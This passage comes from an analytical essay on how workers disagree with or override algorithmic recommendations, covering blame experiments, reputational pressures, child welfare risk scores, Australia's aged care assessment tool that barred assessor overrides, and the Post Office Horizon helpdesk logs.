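It is less clear whether people can actually share blame with a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, had participants judge written scenarios about driving, medicine and military decisions. In one of three studies, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less, whether the agent was a person or a machine. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, people escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. But Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*,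 ran two survey experiments about judges and found no general effect on blame, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. However, respondents who tended to trust elites blamed a judge more for disagreeing with it.

Whether people stay silent depends on the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame they would get. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested this in *Managerial advice-taking* with experienced managers who received advice on a sales forecast. When the managers could plausibly share responsibility with the adviser, they used the advice partly to do so. Otherwise, they focused on accuracy. They preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, unless they thought the AI was socially competent. If that holds generally, people may find it easier to share responsibility with a conversational assistant than with a bare score. The paper also cites earlier research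 on two burdens of overriding a forecast. Managers felt more responsible for a forecast the more they had changed it, and forecasters who had to explain their changes in writing made fewer and smaller ones.

### Penalties for being right

In an experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, people who departed from a model's recommendation received lower bonuses even when their own decision was better and led to a better result. According to a press release distributed by ResponseSource, decision makers received a recommendation from the model and either followed it or used their own judgment. Managers then set the decision makers' bonuses after seeing all of the recommendations, one of them or none.

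The managers blamed people for overriding the algorithm even though they knew that overrides tended to serve their own interests, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (2024), the abstract of a talk by Kremer on what appears to be the same study. The decision makers responded by making too little use of what they knew. The experiment's theory is that managers press staff to follow the algorithm while keeping the option of blaming them if the result is bad. Gaskell adds in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that managers were especially likely to punish overrides after a bad outcome.

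In the inequality, a penalty for a correct override belongs in $E$ because the worker incurs it regardless of who was right, so better judgment can't remove it. Giving managers statistics on how often overrides succeed might not help much if they already know that overrides are usually worthwhile. The researchers recommend helping managers assess the reasons for each departure. This seems more promising, because a manager who knows that most overrides are good may still not know whether a particular one was.

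Neither the press release nor the abstract gives the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts, so it is hard to say how strong the effect was. Managers in a laboratory experiment also have little history with the person they are paying. A real manager might have spent several years learning whose overrides to trust, or defending the tool to senior colleagues.

Interviews suggest that people face the same pressure at work, even without an explicit fine. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers about the systems they use in healthcare, finance and management. A recruiting director said that once the AI has recommended something, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Colleagues usually went along with the recommendation, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team. Doctors, by contrast, described checking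 and overruling the software as an ordinary part of their job.

This contrast comes partly from how Lee and colleagues sorted their cases, because they put a tool in the management group when people were expected to follow it and had to justify departing from it. The sixteen interviews also can't show how common each arrangement is, but they do show that a recommendation can put the burden of proof on whoever disagrees, even when everyone is formally free to reject it.

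Some workers had objections but no obvious way to act on them. Two bank branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but the lending system gave the managers little way to record such circumstances. At a restaurant or retail chain, a crew member wondered why the scheduling software kept giving one colleague the same station. The crew member could not see the software's criteria, and so could not turn this doubt about the whole system into a complaint. The software had also replaced conversations in which workers used to ask managers such questions.

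When someone came to check, the crew followed the schedule for a while and then went back to doing what they preferred. They disagreed without objecting, so the company could see that they were ignoring the schedule but couldn't tell whether it was bad or they just disliked it. A supply chain analyst in the same study defended compliance, saying that one person who ignores the system can disrupt everybody else's work. Pressure to comply can be reasonable when jobs depend on each other, but it makes a separate way to object more important.

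People can feel this pressure without anyone reprimanding them. Anna Kawakami and colleagues, in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), interviewed and observed workers at the Allegheny County hotline, some of whom thought the county was watching how often they overrode the screening tool. Workers there had earlier made up for faulty scores, so the pressure did not stop all overrides. But a worker who believes there is an acceptable number of overrides may save them for the most obvious cases and not act on other doubts.

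### Pressure to look independent

Two experiments by David Almog found the opposite pressure. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog 2025), 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork sorted images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then switch to it. An HR specialist would review the results, and 30 percent of the workers would receive an offer to do the job again at double pay. The specialist would see every worker's accuracy, and for some workers also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see.

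Workers switched from their first answer to the AI's advice in 30.5 percent of cases when their switching was private, but in only 26.2 percent when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. Workers whose switching was visible spent slightly longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to switch, and they turned down more good advice, although they knew that the specialist evaluating them had been told to judge them on their expected accuracy at the same AI-assisted task. Telling workers that the specialist had heard about their strong track records didn't help.

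Almog then let workers choose which quality the public feedback on their profile should emphasize. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether their use of AI was above or below average. Their worry had some basis, because returning workers who later rated others marked them down for using the AI, despite a financial incentive to favor whoever would be most accurate. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

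The effect occurs even when no job is at stake. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task online and then joined a video call of a minute or two with a stranger to hear whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half of them knew that the stranger would also compare their use of AI with the average. Those people used AI less, by 4.5 percentage points, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, so they gave up some chance of the bonus to look independent.

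Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows how such behavior can be rational. In the model, a worker uses a private hunch and an algorithm's forecast to predict which of two outcomes will occur. A high-skill worker's hunches are more accurate than the algorithm, and a low-skill worker's are less accurate. Only the worker knows which type they are. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's prediction and the outcome, and the worker wants the manager to believe they are skilled.

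The firm would do best if low-skill workers always followed the algorithm. But then only high-skill workers would override it, so any override would prove skill, and low-skill workers would start overriding too. In Weitzner's equilibrium, high-skill workers report their own hunches, and low-skill workers override some of the time when their hunches conflict with the algorithm. Without the algorithm, both types could report honestly, because the manager would judge them only on whether they were right.

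As an illustration, suppose the algorithm is right 75 percent of the time, high-skill workers 90 percent and low-skill workers 60 percent, with equal numbers of each type. In the model's equilibrium, low-skill workers override the algorithm in about two thirds of the cases where they disagree with it. This lowers their accuracy to about 65 percent, from the 75 percent they would get by always following it. It also makes an override weaker evidence that the algorithm is wrong. If only high-skill workers overrode, 75 percent of overrides would be right, but in equilibrium only 54 percent are. A manager who learns to discount overrides as a result will also discount the correct ones.

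### Which pressure to expect

Looking independent can be added to the earlier inequality as a benefit, $B$, which makes overriding cheaper:

$$q > \frac{O+E-B}{F+O}$$

With the earlier costs, a benefit of 3 lowers the threshold from 90 to 30 percent, so the nurse would override recommendations that were probably right. Both pressures can exist in the same workplace, and the balance between them varies.

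One influence on whether people object is what others can see them do. In Almog's study, workers adopted the AI's answer less often when evaluators could see how often they adopted it. The Allegheny workers thought the county was counting how often they departed from the tool, and felt pressure to do so less. Both groups wanted to do less of what they thought someone was counting. The recruiting team may not have counted anything, but only departures needed an explanation, which drew attention to them in much the same way.

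Whether people feel more pressure to conform or to look independent may also depend on whether observers believe that a person can beat the tool. Weitzner's result depends on some workers being better than the algorithm. If a manager thinks the tool is better than everyone on the staff, an override cannot show skill and may look like stubbornness. So the pressure to conform is probably strongest where an organization has introduced a tool as more accurate than its employees. The pressure to look independent is probably strongest where people's standing depends on their own judgment, as it does for a specialist doctor. No study here tests this comparison directly.

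People can still care about appearances when they are rewarded for accuracy. *Incentives, framing, and reliance on algorithmic advice*, an experiment with almost 1,500 participants, found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on performance or on competing with others than when it was fixed. But Almog's freelancers were competing on accuracy for better-paid work, and they still turned down good advice when an evaluator could see them take it.

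Whether people object also depends on what the algorithm recommends. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision maker who finds an error more painful when the algorithm had advised against it. A doctor may order a recommended test for fear of missing a diagnosis after ignoring the algorithm's advice, and may feel safer taking a risk when the algorithm agrees. This suggests that it is harder to object to a false alarm than to a missed danger, because someone who dismisses a warning may have to answer for a disaster, while someone who adds a precaution usually has to answer only for its cost. An organization could therefore hear much more about the dangers its tool misses than about its false alarms.

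### A county where staff discounted the score

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, had little trouble disagreeing with a statistical model's risk scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. As part of a randomized trial, some teams could see the model's score, from 1 to 20, for a child's risk of being removed from home within two years. These teams formed an opinion of each report, looked at the score and then made a final decision.

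When the score differed from their view, the caseworkers usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They thought it gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or lacked the context they had. One said of a surprising score that "it doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily". A high score changed the final decision in only two cases, and scores were not significantly associated with decisions overall. In both cases the team had meant to close the report but chose to look further after seeing a score of 16 or 20, as one would expect if ignoring a warning is the worse mistake.

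The inequality suggests why these caseworkers found it easy to disagree with the score. They decided by consensus, so nobody had to take sole responsibility for rejecting it. They had learned in training that the score left out the current report and did not require any particular action, which gave them a respectable reason to overrule it. One team did worry that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score", but the transcripts contain little other evidence of pressure from above. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so they may have become more cautious or more deferential later.

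Team members were free to disagree with the model's scores, but their criticisms were not always correct. Some thought that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, although the model did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues also found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's own view. If the team and the model were wrong in the same direction, nobody had a reason to object, even if it was safe to do so.

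### Agreement that comes from copying

The Douglas County teams had formed a view before they saw the score. Almog cites an experiment by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy in which people adopted algorithmic advice significantly more often if they saw it before forming their own beliefs. People who see the answer first may never develop a doubt that would have led them to object, and even people who have doubts can drop them to avoid contradicting a colleague.

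*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) examines how this affects an organization's records. The paper models teams of people and AI agents who review work such as proposed software changes. In a blind review, each reviewer commits to a judgment before seeing anyone else's. In an exposed review, the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict and may copy it.

Suppose a second reviewer working alone would disagree with the first on 20 of 100 changes, but after seeing the first reviewer's verdicts goes along with 15 of those 20. The records will show 95 agreements. A manager will probably take this as strong evidence that the first reviewer, who may be an AI agent, is reliable, but in 15 of those 95 cases the second reviewer had a reason to object and didn't.

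Two reviewers can also agree 95 times because they make the same mistakes, perhaps because they use the same tools or learned from the same data. In Wang's two-reviewer case, the public records look identical whether the agreement comes from copying or from shared errors. Blind review reveals any disagreements that copying had hidden. Reviewers who make the same mistakes will still agree, however, so somebody has to check their verdicts against cases whose correct answers are known.

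Wang's simulations show that records of agreement can mislead, but not how often real reviewers copy earlier verdicts. Ordinary logs may not reveal this either, because they show when a reviewer posted a verdict but not who had read it before posting their own. An organization can measure copying by hiding the first verdict from later reviewers in a random sample of cases and comparing the rate of disagreement with the usual rate. A sample is likely to be enough, and checking more cases may not be worth the cost. In Wang's simulations, buying extra observations could reduce errors but cost more than the improvement was worth.

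## Rules that permit, price or forbid an override

Many of the consequences of disagreeing with a tool are informal, such as a lower bonus or having to defend the choice to the team. Organizations set others by rule. They can let staff override the tool freely, ask for a written reason, require a supervisor's approval, hold staff to a numerical target, or forbid overrides. The rule also affects what record a disagreement leaves and who reads it. This matters most for system-level objections, because nobody can find a pattern in disagreements that were never recorded.

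### What each rule costs and what it records

| Rule | What the objector has to do | What record remains | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Decide differently | The recommendation and the decision, if the organization keeps both | Nobody, unless someone compares the two |
| Written reason | Decide differently and explain why | The reason as well | Auditors or analysts, if anyone reads the reasons |
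| Supervisor's approval | Persuade another person | Approved overrides, and refusals only if someone logs them | The supervisor |
| Numerical target | Stay close to the tool overall | A figure for each worker or team | Managers |
| No override | Accept the recommendation | Appeals by the people affected, but no staff decisions that differ from the tool | Whoever handles the appeals |

Objecting takes the least effort when people can override a recommendation freely, but the organization may learn very little from their objections. The child welfare teams in Douglas County could override a risk score just by deciding otherwise, and outsiders know their reasons only because researchers had transcripts of the meetings.

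Requiring a reason fills that gap, though it takes some typing, and the reasons can be useful, as they were at the Swedish employment service. But organizations may require reasons only for rejecting a recommendation. The UK Home Office has a tool that recommends how to handle immigration cases. Officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained. This makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing. An auditor can also read why officials disagreed, but can't tell an official who studied a case and agreed from one who just clicked "accept". Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would help with both problems.

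An approval rule adds a risk that the supervisor will say no. In the earlier inequality, $q$ was the probability that the recommendation is wrong, $F$ the blame for following a wrong recommendation, $O$ the blame for overriding a right one, and $E$ the effort of overriding. Let $a$ be the chance that the supervisor agrees, and suppose that after a refusal the worker follows the tool and takes the usual blame if it is wrong. Asking is then worthwhile only if

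$$a\,qF > a(1-q)O + E, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{O + E/a}{F+O}$$

The worker spends the effort every time but gets an override only some of the time, which has the same effect as dividing the effort by the chance of success. If $F = O = 1$, the threshold for an override that needs no effort is 50 percent. Requiring a written reason that takes 0.2 units of effort raises the threshold to 60 percent. If the same effort goes into asking a supervisor who agrees half the time, the threshold is 70 percent. If two such supervisors must both agree and they decide independently, it is 90 percent.

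Approval can also make overriding easier, because a supervisor who agrees takes on some of the blame. If sharing the blame halves $O$ and the supervisor agrees 80 percent of the time, the threshold falls back to 50 percent, the same as for a free override. (All these numbers are invented.) A nervous employee with a sympathetic supervisor may therefore prefer needing approval to overriding freely.

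A rule can also make overrides harder in only one direction. Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" case uninvestigated, but the flag did not make it harder to investigate a case the tool had scored low. Such a rule adds to the reluctance people probably already feel about dismissing a warning.

A numerical target can make a worker's ability to override a recommendation depend on their other cases. In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' nursing home stays within 1 percent of the length predicted by an algorithm called nH Predict. For a two-week stay, 1 percent is about three hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left practically no room for judgment. If it applied to an average, an employee who approved extra days for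 one patient would have had to offset them with a shorter stay for another, whatever the merits of either case.

Patients' families sued that month, alleging that the company used the algorithm to deny care and disciplined employees who departed from it. UnitedHealth replied that the tool, nH Predict, does not make coverage decisions, which it said follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. It said the tool helps inform families and care providers about what support a patient may need. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

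If there was such a target, managers could have seen how far each employee strayed from the projections, but not whether the patients needed the extra days. An employee who departed from the tool for good reasons would have looked the same as a careless one.

### An algorithm that assessors had to accept

Australia's system for assessing older people forbids staff from overriding its results. The Support at Home program pays for care that helps people keep living at home. An assessor visits or calls, asks about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of several funding levels, called classifications, and a separate algorithm assigns a priority category.

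The national audit office (ANAO), in *Aged care single assessment system*, describes the tool as using a rules-based algorithm, so it is not modern machine learning. Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make life more complicated for some people than for others with similar abilities and support.

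Formally, humans still decide the classification: an assessor recommends it, and an official called an assessment delegate approves it. But the law requires delegates to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules 2025, and from 1 November 2025 the department treated the algorithm's result as final. Its talking points for calls to assessment organizations stated that if an assessor planned to recommend ongoing home support, the tool's outcome (level 5, for example) "must be accepted by the assessor".

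Assessors could still use the software's override function to recommend short-term programs, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. They were not to use it to change someone's level of home support, for example from 3 to 4. Officials also prepared to tell anyone who asked that assessors could not override the outcome for First Nations people, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests within the assessment.

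In early guidance, the department promised assessors an override function, but it removed the function before the launch, Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. A Senate hearing was later told that the decision to remove it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That was well over a year before assessors had to work under the new rule.

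### The caveats in the data review

In April 2023, the department began a three-month trial of the assessment questions, which produced 22,002 completed assessments. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. In its review, which is among the released documents, Taylor Fry carefully defined what its opinion covered.

Taylor Fry examined the data but not the model built from them. It mainly assessed whether the data suited a system that would operate alongside funding assessments instead of determining funding directly. It thought it prudent to run any classification system for a while without funding consequences. It called the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision "an important consideration in our review". The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to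 remove that person from the decision. Taylor Fry also urged the department to validate the data further before acting on the review.

Some of the data were sparse. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or fewer than about 660 people, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because assessors used those scales only with people who met certain criteria, so the low numbers need not be a fault. Assessors also rarely tested cognition in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

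By the eve of the launch, the trial had become a reason for confidence. Officials had prepared an answer to the question of how anyone would know the algorithm was right, now that assessors could not exercise clinical judgment over the result. It began by saying that the algorithm "is built on data from over 22,000 assessments". That number had been kept, but the advice to run the system without funding consequences first had been dropped, along with the assumption that a person might still decide. This is a good example of uncertainty absorption, and it removed the reservations that would have mattered most to an assessor with doubts.

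The contrast may be less stark than it looks, because the department did more work after the trial. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department said more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm. But the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, pointed out that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

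### Where an assessor's disagreement could go

An assessor who thought a classification was wrong had four options, but none let them challenge the algorithm's judgment in that case.

If the assessor had entered something incorrectly, such as whether someone could climb stairs, a delegate could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. This did not help an assessor who had entered every answer correctly and still thought the result was too low.

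The assessor could also press the override button anyway. The software would then prompt for a reason, but this was mainly evidence that someone had broken the guidance, though under a different rule it would have been a useful record of disagreement. The department planned to monitor override use regularly and to raise inappropriate use with assessment organizations through contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while everyone adjusted. Even so, the organizations held five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, and a manager would have had good reason to tell staff not to use the button.

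A third route was open to the client. Officials had prepared an answer to what would happen if "the client, assessor or delegate" disagreed with the outcome. They described how the algorithm works, then explained that the client or a registered supporter had 28 days from receiving the decision notice to ask the department to reconsider. They did not say what the assessor or the delegate could do.

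A trained assessor's objection could therefore proceed only if the client also objected. The client was an older person who had perhaps just qualified for care because of illness or failing memory, and who might not know that the assessor disagreed. The assessor could presumably tell them, but the client would then have to request a review in writing, and the reviewer would receive a complaint from someone who wanted more funding. The assessor's professional view that the tool had misjudged the case could easily fail to reach the reviewer.

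Finally, assessors could complain about the tool in general. The department invited feedback by email and, in its talking points, instructed officials to ask each organization how its staff were feeling and whether they had raised concerns. But an objection to the whole system needs evidence from many cases, and the rule had removed the most convenient way to collect it. When senators later asked about overrides, the department could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm, The Medical Republic reports. The hearing also covered whether anyone was using the observations assessors wrote in free-text notes, which did not feed into the final result.

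The software could have recorded disagreement without allowing overrides. It could have asked assessors to tick a box if they thought the classification was wrong and to say which level they would have chosen, and their answers would not have changed anyone's funding. Within weeks, the department would have had a count of disagreements by diagnosis and region.

### The department's reasons

The department's main reason for the ban was consistency. It wanted people with similar needs to get similar funding, regardless of which assessor visited. Officials argued that assessors still used their clinical judgment when they completed the assessment, with 11 clinically validated tests available to them. On this view, assessors should apply their expertise to the inputs, because letting them also change the result would bring back the variation that the tool was supposed to remove.

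The poor record of overrides by bail judges and Swedish caseworkers gives this argument some support. Nobody has shown that Australian assessors would do better. Unlike the judges, the assessors talk at length to the people they assess, but the Swedish caseworkers had also met their jobseekers.

The other reason is that money is limited. The department has said this about aged care funding and has described standardization as a way to allocate it consistently and equitably, EconoTimes reports. Assessors see their own client's needs but not those of the next person on the list. If they mostly used overrides to raise classifications, which seems likely, other people would wait longer or receive less under a fixed budget. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals, according to ANAO.

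Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the new system as "delivering faster, more equitable and fairer outcomes" and said assessors had completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, according to Aged Care Insite. Mark Butler, the health minister, said a royal commission had clearly recommended a new assessment system.

These arguments are stronger on consistency than on accuracy. An algorithm that underrates people with a rapidly progressing disease will underrate all of them equally. Assessors can also vary in how they fill in the form, just as they can in how they override, so the tool removes only part of the inconsistency. A limited budget explains why the department would want to cap the number of raised classifications or require approval for each one. It is a weaker argument for allowing no exceptions, and it does not explain why the department would avoid counting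 disagreements, since counting them costs almost nothing.

A ban on overrides can also lead assessors to express disagreement through the inputs. An assessor who cannot change level 3 to level 4 can still reconsider whether the client needs "some" help or "a lot" of help with washing. Nothing here shows that assessors did this. If they did, some clients would get the funding the assessor thought right, but the department would see no disagreement and would be refining its algorithm with data that assessors had adjusted to get around the ban.

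### What the review requests can show

Since client requests were the main formal route for case-level objections, the number of requests became the most widely quoted evidence about the tool. Liao reports 989 requests for review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The 989 came in over roughly seven months, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold. The department had finalised 606 of them by early June 2026:

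| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Reviewers changed 132 (59 percent) of the 224 decisions they either changed or affirmed. Neither this share nor 132 out of hundreds of thousands of decisions is a sound estimate of the tool's error rate, though a critic could cite the first to say the tool is usually wrong and a defender could cite the second to say it rarely is.

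The people who asked for a review were a small and unusual group. Even if the minister's 250,000 assessments were the only ones, fewer than 4 people in 1,000 asked. People are more likely to ask if they think their result is wrong, so a high share of successful requests is what one would expect even from an accurate tool. Suppose that a person with a wrong classification is $k$ times as likely to ask for a review and see it through as a person with a right one. If $r$ is the share of all classifications that are wrong, and reviewers judge every case correctly, then

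$$\frac{132}{92} = k \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}$$

About 22 percent of all classifications are wrong if $k$ is 5, 2.8 percent if $k$ is 50, and 0.3 percent if $k$ is 500. Nobody knows $k$, so the review results could come from a terrible tool or a very good one.

Review requests also provide almost no evidence about classifications that are too high, because few people will complain that their funding is too generous. People with dementia and no family nearby may be both hard to classify and unlikely to write to the department within 28 days. Some of the 215 who withdrew may have got what they needed in another way, and others may have given up.

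The meaning of an affirmed decision is also unclear. The department held that the rules do not allow anyone to approve a classification different from the tool's. If reviewers had to apply the same criteria, they could have affirmed a decision because the algorithm had followed its rules, even if they thought the person needed more care. A reviewer might also change a decision because the client's health had worsened or new details had arrived, which would not mean that the algorithm had made a mistake with the information it had.

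The tenfold rise is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't measure errors either. The program, the law and the kinds of decisions people could challenge all changed at once, and publicity about the tool probably encouraged more people to request reviews. Under the old system, assessors may also have settled some disagreements by using their discretion. If so, part of the rise comes from the same kinds of disagreements going to formal review because no other route is left.

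Like the review figures, collections of bad cases can't show how common errors are. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, but providers have an interest in clients receiving more funding. Such examples can show that a fault exists and what sort of people it affects, which is often enough to justify fixing it. The Ombudsman's investigation didn't test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or establish how often people received a wrong outcome. Finding out would require experienced assessors to classify a random sample of clients without seeing the tool's answers, so that the two sets of results could be compared.

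### Changing the rule from outside

Assessors who wanted the ban on overrides lifted first needed to know who could lift it. The department told assessment organizations that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules did not permit a classification different from the tool's. In *Senate Speech* (March 2026), Senator Scarr objected that the user guide ruled out overrides but section 81-10 did not mention them. The senator had been raising the case of a person with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress within months, who had sought more support.

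The Ombudsman later took the view that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. This is compatible with Scarr's observation, because a rule that fixes the criteria for every level can leave no room for discretion even if it never mentions overrides. If the Ombudsman is right, a sympathetic official could not have solved the problem by rewriting the manual, and the objection had to reach people who could change the law.

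It got there largely through politicians, advocates and oversight bodies. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight and accessible review essential. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter. A member of the government's own aged care advisory panel compared the tool to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and the structure of co-payments among the features that might be undermining the program's aim of helping people stay at home.

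The government's first concession, announced on 3 June 2026, was a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to recognize how urgent their cases were. This probably helped those people quickly, but a patient with a rarer disease and a similar problem would need someone to campaign for another exception.

On 2 July, the Senate passed a bill co-sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would give qualified assessors a general power to vary the algorithm's result if, in their clinical judgment, it was wrong. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool had been used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm's result was wrong could ask for a new assessment. According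 to Aged Care Insite, the power is for cases where the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority. If so, assessors could not use it to lower classifications that are too high, and the department's concern about cost would be reasonable.

Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the governing Labor party opposed the bill, but that Rae promised the government would develop its own form of human oversight. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it. In August, the Senate again voted against the automated assessments, this time in a non-binding motion.

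The government then offered an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the classification does not seem to match the person's needs. As Liao describes it, assessors may revise the information they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called this "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and asked for more detail on how people could appeal. The pathway is an improvement because it gives assessors a way to raise doubts, but it treats every disagreement as a problem with the inputs. An assessor who thinks the formula gives too little weight to some condition would have to express that by describing the client differently.

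The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the report said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers turned into results. The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one to explain automated decisions and let people seek review, and the other to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

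A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official acknowledged in the same email that the published rules covered only the first two of the three layers and left out the equations for the compounding factors. People with the equations could work out why the tool had produced a classification, but an assessor or client without them could not. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the release but could not yet tell whether it would let independent specialists recalculate a person's classification.

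The Ombudsman also recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. This is closer to a supervisor's approval than the Senate's bill is, because the assessor who met the client would have to convince a delegate instead of changing the result directly, as the bill would allow. The delegate could apply a common standard across many cases but would depend on the assessor's written record. As worded, the recommendation would also let the delegate raise or lower a classification.

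The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, fourteen months after assessors lost the ability to change a home-support classification. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The reviewers will be able to study hundreds of thousands of classifications, but they will have no record of which ones the assessors thought were wrong unless the department has collected that information another way.

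## What happens to an objection on its way up the hierarchy

Australia's aged care assessors had almost nowhere to send an objection. Most organizations have more routes, through help desks, supervisors, technical teams and lawyers, but objections still fail to reach decision makers. Outsiders seldom see how this happens because the evidence is in call logs, drafts and internal emails. Official inquiries obtained such records for three scandals, which involved Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software; Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare payments; and the Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents who received childcare benefits.

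None of the objections in this section was about modern machine learning. Horizon kept accounts, and Robodebt applied a simple arithmetic rule. The Dutch authority did have a risk model that learned from past applications, but the memo described below concerns a fraud investigation into one childminding agency's customers, which officials had started themselves. As with other older evidence, the human obstacles probably apply to AI better than the technical ones, because most of the help desk staff, managers and lawyers never looked inside the software. But an engineer could in principle find a Horizon bug in the logs, and a lawyer could compare Robodebt's rule with the statute. Someone who doubts a neural network's output may have no faulty line of code or unlawful formula to point to.

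All three cases ended in public inquiries because something had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often organizations handle objections well.

### A shortfall passed between two help desks

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran branches under contract, had to repay the shortfalls it reported, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts.

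Lee Castleton ran the Marine Drive branch in Bridlington, where the weekly accounts began to show missing money in January 2004. Castleton could call the Post Office's own helpline or Fujitsu's helpdesk. Behind the helpdesk was a technical team, the System Support Centre, which could examine the software's records. A hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) went through the call logs:

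| Date in 2004 | Who took the call | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 21 January | Post Office helpline | Logged the first two losses |
| 28 January | Fujitsu helpdesk | Noted three weekly losses (£1,103, £4,230.97 and about £2,500), said the Post Office must investigate before anyone treated this as a software problem, and closed the call after eight minutes |
| 29 January | Post Office helpline | Checked the latest figures, found no cause and suggested moving the loss to a suspense account; when Castleton asked for a closer look at the branch's archived transactions, arranged for Castleton to study them |
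| 29 January | Fujitsu helpdesk | Said Castleton needed a new referral from the Post Office, and closed the call after five minutes |
| 13 February | Fujitsu helpdesk | Explained an oddity in the list of cheques and told Castleton to call back if it happened again |
| 25 February | Fujitsu helpdesk | Told a clerk in the morning to call back later; in the evening, passed the case to the System Support Centre |

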